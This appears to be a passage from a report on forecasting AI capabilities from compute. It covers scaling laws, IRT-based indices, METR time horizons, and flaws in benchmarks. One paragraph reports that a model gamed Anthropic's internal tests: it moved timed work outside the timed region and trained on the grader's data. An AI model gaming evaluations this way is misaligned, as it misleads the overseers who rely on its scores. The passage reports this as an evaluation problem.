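OpenAI attempted such a conversion before the emergence dispute reached its height. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = α / *C*^*k*

where *C* is training compute and α and *k* are constants fitted to the small models. OpenAI registered the forecast before training ended. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and published the result for the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. Four of the others went almost as well. On the easiest group GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

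The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems because the small models solved them too rarely to estimate a pass rate. The report also acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI's formula has the same shape as the one in the mirage paper. Suppose that ten times more compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. The new pass rate is then the square root of the old one. Starting from a pass rate of 0.01%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise it to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The pass rate stays nearly flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off, even though the same rule applies at every step.

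In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple tested nearly the same formula on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For multiple-choice tests, they first subtracted the score a model would get by guessing. They fitted the curve to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with an error of 0.5 points on a science test and 5.6 on GSM8K.

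These forecasts are good, but they reach slightly less than a tenfold increase in compute, and the largest models used less than one ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The team dropped runs that scored less than five points above chance, because they disturbed the fit. It trained all the models with the same recipe and tested them before any later training such as reinforcement learning. Models trained on ordinary web text alone did no better than chance on code and mathematics, so the curves are specific to a particular mixture of training text.

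Krajewski and colleagues also compared their formula with the more common two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The two-stage method fitted the existing runs well, but its errors on larger runs were about three times as large as their formula's, because errors in the predicted loss grew when the second stage converted it into accuracy.

Loss may still be useful for comparing models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ. They add that those abilities may be impossible to know in advance. Rivals could be compared by loss if they trained on the same data and published their losses, but they generally do neither.

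Mathematics problems that require a written solution are a harder test than multiple choice. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters whose developers saved copies throughout training. The researchers gave each copy many attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 competition problems. They then tried to predict the results of the model trained with the most compute, using only results from those trained with less.

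On GSM8K, the forecasts were useful only if they included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With only smaller models, the fitted constants were unstable and the errors grew. With such a model included, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate settled at about 10% for a single attempt per problem. If the true pass rate were 10%, an error of that size would put the forecast between 8% and 13%.

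A developer planning a tenfold step normally has a recent model trained with a tenth of the planned compute, so this range would be enough. The limit matters more for long-range forecasts, because two orders of magnitude cover roughly three years of growth in frontier training compute. The result also comes from one small model family on one test.

The same team found that the probability a model gives to a correct written solution is a steadier signal. The constants linking this probability to the pass rate hardly changed even when the team used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But the final forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a forecaster would still have to predict that probability for the larger model.

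Van Adrichem and colleagues addressed the problem of near-zero scores by giving models part of a correct solution, in amounts they could vary continuously. Small Delphi models that almost never solved a GSM8K problem unaided solved some with enough help. Accuracy rose smoothly with both help and compute, and the team fitted a single curve relating accuracy to both. To forecast a larger model's unaided score, they set the amount of help in the curve to zero.

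In the most successful version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the small model's choice of each token. Using Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, the team predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. The ordinary curve fitted to the same models was off by 13 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The worst ordinary forecast, based on two small Qwen2.5 models, was that a larger one would solve nearly every problem in a mathematics competition, but it solved 12%.

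The averages in the main results leave out combinations in which every model scored zero, because predicting another zero seemed trivial. But in practice a forecaster doesn't know whether the next model will also score zero, and needs a method that rarely predicts an ability too early. The Delphi forecasts also depended on repeating the small runs with several random seeds. With one run at each of the original sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

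### How often the trends hold

Most of these successes came from a single recipe. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts across recipes in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*. They fitted a formula to versions of two of Meta's Llama 2 models and applied it to other models. For the largest Llama 2 model, with about five times the compute, the errors were at most 3 points on arithmetic, common sense and translation. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, with 13 times the compute, the errors were 2 points on arithmetic, 10 on common sense and 5 on translation. A small Gemma model scored 26 points above its common-sense forecast, even though it had used less compute than either model behind the formula.

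Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced fixed formulas with a small neural network, trained on the records of 144 training runs to predict how scores on 66 tasks would develop. After seeing the first fifth of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 2.0 points, against 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true future loss. On model families unlike those used for fitting, the standard formulas' errors were about four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs. The neural network did better, but it too only extended runs that had already begun and did not predict a larger model's scores from those of smaller ones.

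*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives the most pessimistic count. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to predict. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up could also change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The groups had trained on some of the same text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another test, BoolQ, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Some of the 61% may therefore be failures of measurement that larger models or better tests might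 fix, but a forecaster would have to know in advance which ones.

A model's abilities depend on much besides compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines about 7,000 open-weight models, most of which had received further training after pretraining. Scores varied widely among models with similar pretraining compute, and among the original pretrained models, a larger one sometimes scored below a smaller one. The paper therefore estimates what is attainable at each level of compute as the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics test and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

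On four of six tests, the attainable score for a given amount of compute stayed almost the same from one period to the next. In mathematics it kept rising, because developers found better ways to train models after pretraining. Pretrained models were already close to the attainable score on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following tests. A rival's pretraining compute therefore predicts what its model knows better than how well it reasons.

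Even the stable results are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they did not test predictions beyond the largest run. Taking compute into account reduced their forecast error by only about a fifth compared with assuming the same attainable score for every model. The reduction was small partly because models from one period on one leaderboard cover a limited range of compute, but it also suggests that methods can matter as much as scale within such a range.

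The optimists and the pessimists are partly describing different tasks. OpenAI set aside the hardest problems, and Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored near chance, while Lourie, Hu and Cho kept every task in their sample. If smaller models sometimes succeed at a task and the training recipe stays the same, a developer can probably forecast the effect of a tenfold increase in compute to within several points, which is accurate enough to plan a product. The pessimists have the better case when an outsider knows only a rival's compute, or when every existing model fails at the task. The hint experiments are the best reason to expect this to change, though so far they cover only problems with known solutions.

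### Abilities with no early signal

The abilities that would matter most between rival states are largely missing from this research. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues point out that none of the 46 tasks in the pessimistic count required a model to produce open-ended work, such as research. Most of the other tests have short answers that a computer can check.

Carrying out a complete attack on a protected computer network is one such ability. The attacker must find a way in, gain further access and reach the target without failing at any stage, so small models score zero on the whole task for the reason given in the table of steps. Testers can measure the stages separately, or start a model partway through a successful attack and see whether it can finish. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest the second approach for AI agent tasks, but they did not try it on any safety test. They estimate that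 one full attempt by a frontier model on the British AI Security Institute's simulated networks costs $3,000 to $5,000. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, repeating the full attack until it succeeds would cost about $3 million to $5 million on average.

Testers have even less to measure for a scientific discovery that nobody has made. Without a known correct solution, they can't give hints or track the solution's probability in small models. The planning trap that Pruet and colleagues described, which a system avoids only if it looks eight decisions ahead, presents a similar difficulty. An analyst could track how planning depth grows, but would have to know that the eighth decision was the one that mattered.

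A score of zero on such a task is therefore weak evidence of how the next model will perform. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 3%, or it could be one in a million. Under the square-root rule used above, ten times more compute would raise the first rate to 17% and the second to 0.1%, so a rival would gain a usable new ability from a single tenfold increase only in the first case.

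## Putting different models on one scale

The forecasts for the Delphi models covered one family of models on one test at a time. A government that compares a new model with its predecessor, or its own country's best model with a rival's, needs a unit that works for all of them. Ability has no natural unit, and percentage scores depend too much on the test. In April 2026, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as part of its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 mini by 8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 37 on PortBench, one that CAISI keeps private.

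Some researchers have tried to get round this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of tests from each other. Others measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

### Ability and difficulty from the same results

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. CAISI uses its simplest form:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is a model's ability, δ is a task's difficulty and *p* is the chance that the model completes the task. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Each additional unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7.

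Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer estimates them by starting with a guess for every model and every task, then adjusting the guesses until they make the actual results as probable as possible. Suppose model A solves 50% of the tasks on test X and 27% on test Y, and the tasks within each test are equally hard. X's difficulty then equals A's ability, and Y is one unit harder. Model B takes only Y and solves 73%, so its ability is one unit above Y's difficulty and two units above A's ability. The formula predicts that B would solve 88% of X, a test it never took.

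Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies. The method can compare A and B only if they have a test in common or other models link their tests.

CAISI converts its results to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. One unit of θ equals about 174 points. The table gives the success rates of two invented models, A at 1000 points and B at 1400.

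| Task difficulty | Model A (1000) | Model B (1400) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 91% | 99% |
| 1000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1400 | 9% | 50% |
| 1800 | 1% | 9% |
| 2200 | 0.1% | 1% |

The tenfold odds apply to each task, not to the average score on a test. If half the tasks on a test have difficulty 600 and half have 1800, A averages 46% and B 54%. If every task has difficulty 1200, A averages 24% and B 76%. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a gap of 8 points on one test and 52 on another.

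CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about nineteen times those of GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber-security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This is reasonable, but a ministry worried mainly about cyber-attacks would give cyber-security more weight and could get a different gap.

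### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI's formula assumes that all tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones equally sharply. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, drops this assumption and uses models' overall scores on each test instead of their answers to single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* the test's difficulty and α the test's slope. Two of the tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models near its own level better, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

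Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It fits the results for all models together, so a model's score can change when results for other models arrive, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end provide little information.

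The fit uses no data on compute or release dates, so analysts can compare the resulting scores with compute without circular reasoning. Ho, Denain and colleagues made this comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI. They fitted 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a different unit from the ECI's. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share a training recipe. On average, ability rose by 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

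A tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 0.39, or about ten ECI points, which is roughly half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The best models were improving by 0.55 a year from all causes, so the tenfold increase equals about eight months of progress. Separate estimates for the three generations range from six to ten months.

This is one of the few direct estimates of the gain on a general scale from ten times more compute, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only four models per generation, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so much less from compute than the previous two generations. They also assumed that each tenfold increase brings the same gain at every scale, and the effect of a tenfold increase in later training can't be estimated from Llama models.

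How many months of lag a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leading models were improving at the time. GPT-5.5 came out eight months after GPT-5 and scored about 8 points higher. But Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, a lag of only four months. The scores are also quite uncertain. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 155 to 166, and that 11-point width is about as large as the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in training compute.

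Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It combined Epoch's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, for about 300 models. Few models and tests appear in both datasets, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with the public ones. It also found few benchmarks hard enough to match its newest model's ability, which made that model's score uncertain, and it said the choice of benchmarks was the largest source of uncertainty. Anthropic was using the score by a later release as a proxy for whether a model was much more advanced than the last, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Outsiders can't recompute the score because they don't have the internal tests.

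### Measuring tasks in human time

An ECI of 150 gives no hint of what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a unit with a plainer meaning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long a skilled person needs, and the model itself is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security, and estimates the length of the others. It then fits

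*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is the one from item response theory, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The 80% horizon equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a tenth if β is 0.6. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

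Time horizon estimates become unreliable when models can do even the longest test tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If a model solved all 228, its best-fitting horizon would be infinite. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest. METR's best estimate of its horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

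Near the top of the range of task lengths, the shape of the fitted curve affects a model's estimated time horizon as much as the hard tasks do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had completed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope gently and fall to 50% success only at much longer tasks. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a handful of optimisation problems on which the model had done very well. Since May 2026 METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable.

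The unit also depends on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the same idea to a different set of machine-learning problems and put Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. Its horizons doubled about every five months, roughly the pace Ho and colleagues derived from their index. The growth rate seems to vary less between sets of tasks than the level does, so horizons are more useful for estimating how many months separate two models than for judging which jobs either could take over.

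Ho and colleagues linked the two kinds of scale, finding that their ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Combined with their estimate for compute, this implies that a tenfold increase in training compute makes the horizon about four times as long, or between three and five and a half times if the Llama generations are taken separately. This figure is a rough guide at best because it carries the errors of both fits.

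### When the test is too easy or the answers are known

A benchmark distinguishes well only between models whose ability is near its difficulty, which is why the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares it to a measuring instrument. In item response theory, the information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly. A question the model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time, and a question it gets right 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much.

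A test can hide a large jump in capability if the best models already score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes this problem in many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview in cyber-security. Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws, but this was hard to see until researchers released harder tests. An analyst looking at the first results could have concluded that the two companies were level.

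SWE-bench Verified tests models on real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes the project's own automatic tests. OpenAI published this checked selection of problems in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. If the tests rejected every correct solution to a tenth of the problems, a perfect programmer would score 90%, and a model that scored higher would probably have memorised what the tests expected.

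CAISI still included SWE-bench Verified that April. GPT-5.5 scored 81%, Opus 4.6 79% and GPT-5.4 mini 73%, although CAISI's overall scale put them at 1260, 999 and 749. On PortBench, which no developer can have trained on, they scored 78%, 60% and 41%. The contrast suggests that SWE-bench Verified could no longer measure the distance between these models. It doesn't prove that memorisation was the cause, because the two tests require different skills, and PortBench involves rewriting programs in another language.

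Developers can also prepare for a test without seeing its questions. *How to game the METR plot* argued that the 2025 horizons depended on just 14 tasks of one to four hours. It added that the topics were public, so a company could train for them even by accident. A commenter replied that other sets of tasks show the same exponential trend. That supports the trend, but a single company's result could still be inflated.

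Sometimes a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos Preview moved the work it was meant to speed up outside the part of the program being timed. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic discarded these runs after checking the full records, but an evaluator who saw only the final scores would have counted them as successes.

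### The same model with different tools

An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act step by step, and partly on how many tokens it may use. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench. It reports that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget. Anthropic had to rerun tests of Opus 4.6 after discovering that a bug had limited some of its models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million.

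CAISI gives each model the same budget, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what a rival could do. A state trying to break into a network would use the scaffold that best suited its model and pay for more tokens if they helped. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. This comes closer to measuring the best a model can do, but the comparison between models then depends on how well METR tuned the scaffold for each one.

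### Uneven and unreliable abilities

Using a single score means assuming that a model which is better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues found that this holds fairly well for most benchmarks, with some exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. If a state trained a model mainly for cyber-attacks, the model's overall score would understate the threat. Epoch now publishes a separate index built only from cyber-security tests, which would be a better guide if someone could test the model.

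Averages also hide how reliable a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's ceiling, the hardest work it can do, from its floor, the simple work it never gets wrong. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the ceiling. Their test has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, so a model has to handle close variants of the same problem.

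The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues counted a family of prompts only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants. The twelve models that they compared in detail each solved 98.5% to 100% of the families at least once, but the share solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Two rivals' models could therefore score about the same when one success is enough, yet differ greatly in what they could safely be left to do alone. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so consistency may be higher in text-only work.

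METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, nearly all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Equal steps, unequal value

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Another curve, with the scale stretched to match, could fit the same results equally well and make the steps unequal. Epoch adds that other quantities need not rise linearly with the ECI. When it launched the index, each 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

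The value of a step depends on how people use the model. Suppose a network attack has a difficulty of 2200 on the Elo-style scale and each attempt costs $4,000, the middle of van Adrichem and colleagues' estimate for one of the British AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

| Model's rating | Chance of success | Average cost of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.1% | $4 million |
| 1400 | 1% | $400,000 |
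| 1800 | 9% | $44,000 |
| 2200 | 50% | $8,000 |

The same gain in points can be worth different amounts to different attackers. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed gains most from the first two steps, each of which cuts the average number of attempts needed by about nine-tenths. If the first failure would alert the defender, those steps are worth little and the last step is worth a great deal, because it raises the chance of success from 9% to 50%.

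In economic work, the value of a step can also shrink because other things start to limit the result. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, but most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a day of a professional's work. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this sped up its overall research progress less than twofold, partly because testing ideas at scale takes compute. It calculated that doubling the pace this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw.

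## What happened when released models took a large step

In a ladder like Delphi, a tenfold step changes the compute and little else. Between released models, companies usually also change the training text, the design, the post-training and how long the model runs on each answer, so analysts have to work out how much of the result came from compute. But only released models provide public evidence at the largest scale, because the biggest Delphi model used 10²³ FLOP and Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much.

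### Averages over many models

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots test scores against training compute for models from many developers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a mathematics test, the gain was about 17 points, but individual models' scores varied much more around the trend.

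These figures can hold only over a middle range. At 12 points a step, a model that starts at 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, would reach 100% after little more than six steps, but real scores level off before then. Better methods also distort the slope, and can make it too steep or too flat. Models with more compute tend to be newer, so some of the gain attributed to compute comes from better methods. But Denain notes that recent models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones trained with the same compute, and good scores from small new models flatten the line. Many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, are missing because there are no compute estimates for them.

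An online analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared Epoch AI's compute estimates with METR's 50% time horizons. Its fitted line implies that ten times more compute makes the horizon about five times as long (10^0.694). The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, and a model's release date predicted its horizon better than its compute did. With GPT models alone, the factor fell to 3.2 and the fit improved, but that line is based on only four models.

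The author concedes that the data can't separate compute from better methods. Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both had reasoning training, lie above a line through the older GPT models. Ho and colleagues' results for Llama imply a factor of about four, between the two estimates here. That figure is better because models within one Llama generation share training methods. But all three estimates depend on METR's horizons, so they aren't independent.

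In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measures the gain against the spread of ability among people. Greenblatt guesses that ten times more effective compute raises a model's ability by slightly more than one standard deviation within a profession, and also allows three times as many copies to run, each 25% faster. In a profession of two million people, someone who rises from three standard deviations above the median to four moves from about 2,700th place to 63rd.

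The guess rests mainly on exams that many people have taken. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. Greenblatt puts the increase in effective compute between the two models at 10 to 30 times, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold step. Comparing OpenAI's first reasoning models gives a similar result. In competitive programming and on a mathematics competition, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but the size of the step from o1-preview to o1 is Greenblatt's own guess.

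Greenblatt calls the error bars "huge", and rougher comparisons with brain size and AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays Go, gave estimates of two to six standard deviations. The estimates are also for a tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. A country with ten times its rival's chips gains this much only if its methods are as good, and the rival could close that gap with methods ten times as efficient.

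### GPT-4.5: a large step with a disputed result

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article, estimated that the model had about five times as many parameters as GPT-4 and was trained on twice as much text, which together imply ten times the compute. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model, gave the same figure for pretraining. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute by ten gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5.

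*Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports that Karpathy found GPT-4.5 a little better at everything, but in ways that were hard to point to. He remembered the same difficulty from two years earlier, when a group looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. In Karpathy's informal polls comparing answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, people preferred GPT-4o in four rounds out of five. In OpenAI's own comparison, however, GPT-4.5 won between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, depending on the type of question.

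Tests showed a clearer improvement. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and Aider's test consists of programming problems in several languages. Willison gives these results:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, false answers (lower is better) | 61.8% | 37.1% | o1 44%, o3-mini 80.3% |
| Aider programming, problems solved | 23.1% | 45% | o3-mini 60.4%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65% |

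GPT-4.5's odds of avoiding a false answer and of solving a programming problem were each about 2.7 times GPT-4o's, an improvement of one unit of log-odds. That is a solid gain, but it looked poor in programming because smaller models with reasoning training had gained more.

Much of the disagreement about GPT-4.5 therefore came from comparing it with different models. Its programming score was nearly double GPT-4o's but 20 points below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI seems to have cared about the comparison with Claude. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI newsletter Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an earlier Claude Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

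GPT-4o was also an awkward baseline for measuring a tenfold step, because the tenfold figure refers to the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had spent nearly two years improving. According to Interconnects, OpenAI had probably even trained the then-current version of GPT-4o on GPT-4.5's outputs. If so, GPT-4o already contained part of the gain, and comparing the two models understates what the extra compute achieved. OpenAI could also experiment faster with GPT-4o because it was smaller, and so could refine its later training more.

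Price also affected opinions of GPT-4.5. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times as much as GPT-4o. It took 112 seconds to draw the pelican on a bicycle that Willison asked for. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might not keep offering the model to developers. OpenAI wrote in the first system card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but removed the sentence from the version published with the launch.

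The test results fit at least two explanations for the modest gains, which have different implications for the next step. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) notes reports that companies were running out of good text, which would reduce the return on any larger run. It also suggests that OpenAI hadn't given GPT-4.5 effective reinforcement learning, because doing so is inconvenient with such a large model. In that case, the extra pretraining may have created abilities that later training had yet to bring out.

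### A forecast of faster progress

Around the time of GPT-4.5's release, Epoch AI published a forecast for the rest of 2025. Its analyst argued that progress since GPT-4 had felt slow because nobody had increased training compute tenfold again. The leading companies were about to release models trained with around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the analyst expected a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If methods doubled in efficiency every five months, a tenfold increase in compute was worth about 17 months of better methods. Adding the ten months of such progress left in the year gave 27 months' worth of improvement by the end of 2025.

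Grok 3 was the first test of the argument. xAI released it that February, and it is the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It was only somewhat better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite using roughly ten times the compute, but it was a massive improvement over Grok 2, which had used a tenth to a fifteenth as much compute as Grok 3. According to the forecast, the comparison with Grok 2 is the right one because both models come from the same company, and the small lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is due to xAI's weaker methods. The forecast includes the caveat that part of Grok 3's gain came from xAI catching up on methods, so even the comparison with Grok 2 overstates the effect of compute. Redwood Research adds that xAI seems to have made Grok 3 smaller than the ideal size for its compute, which would have reduced the gain.

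Progress did speed up, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found from its index. The forecast's specific predictions were less accurate. Its median for the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 90%, but the best in CAISI's tests the following April was 81%. This miss is weak evidence about ability, because CAISI's scores tend to be low and faulty grading may have made 90% impossible for any model. It is more informative that the forecast underestimated agents on long tasks. It predicted that they would still struggle with these after two more years' worth of progress, but by February 2026 METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a time horizon of 12 hours, although METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

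The forecast was also largely wrong about the cause. It based most of its argument on growth in pretraining, but growth in reinforcement learning, which it had mentioned might be a hundredfold, turned out to matter more. In September 2025 Epoch AI found that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest runs had continued to grow about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller ones from competitors.

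### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue the pattern, according to Transformer. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

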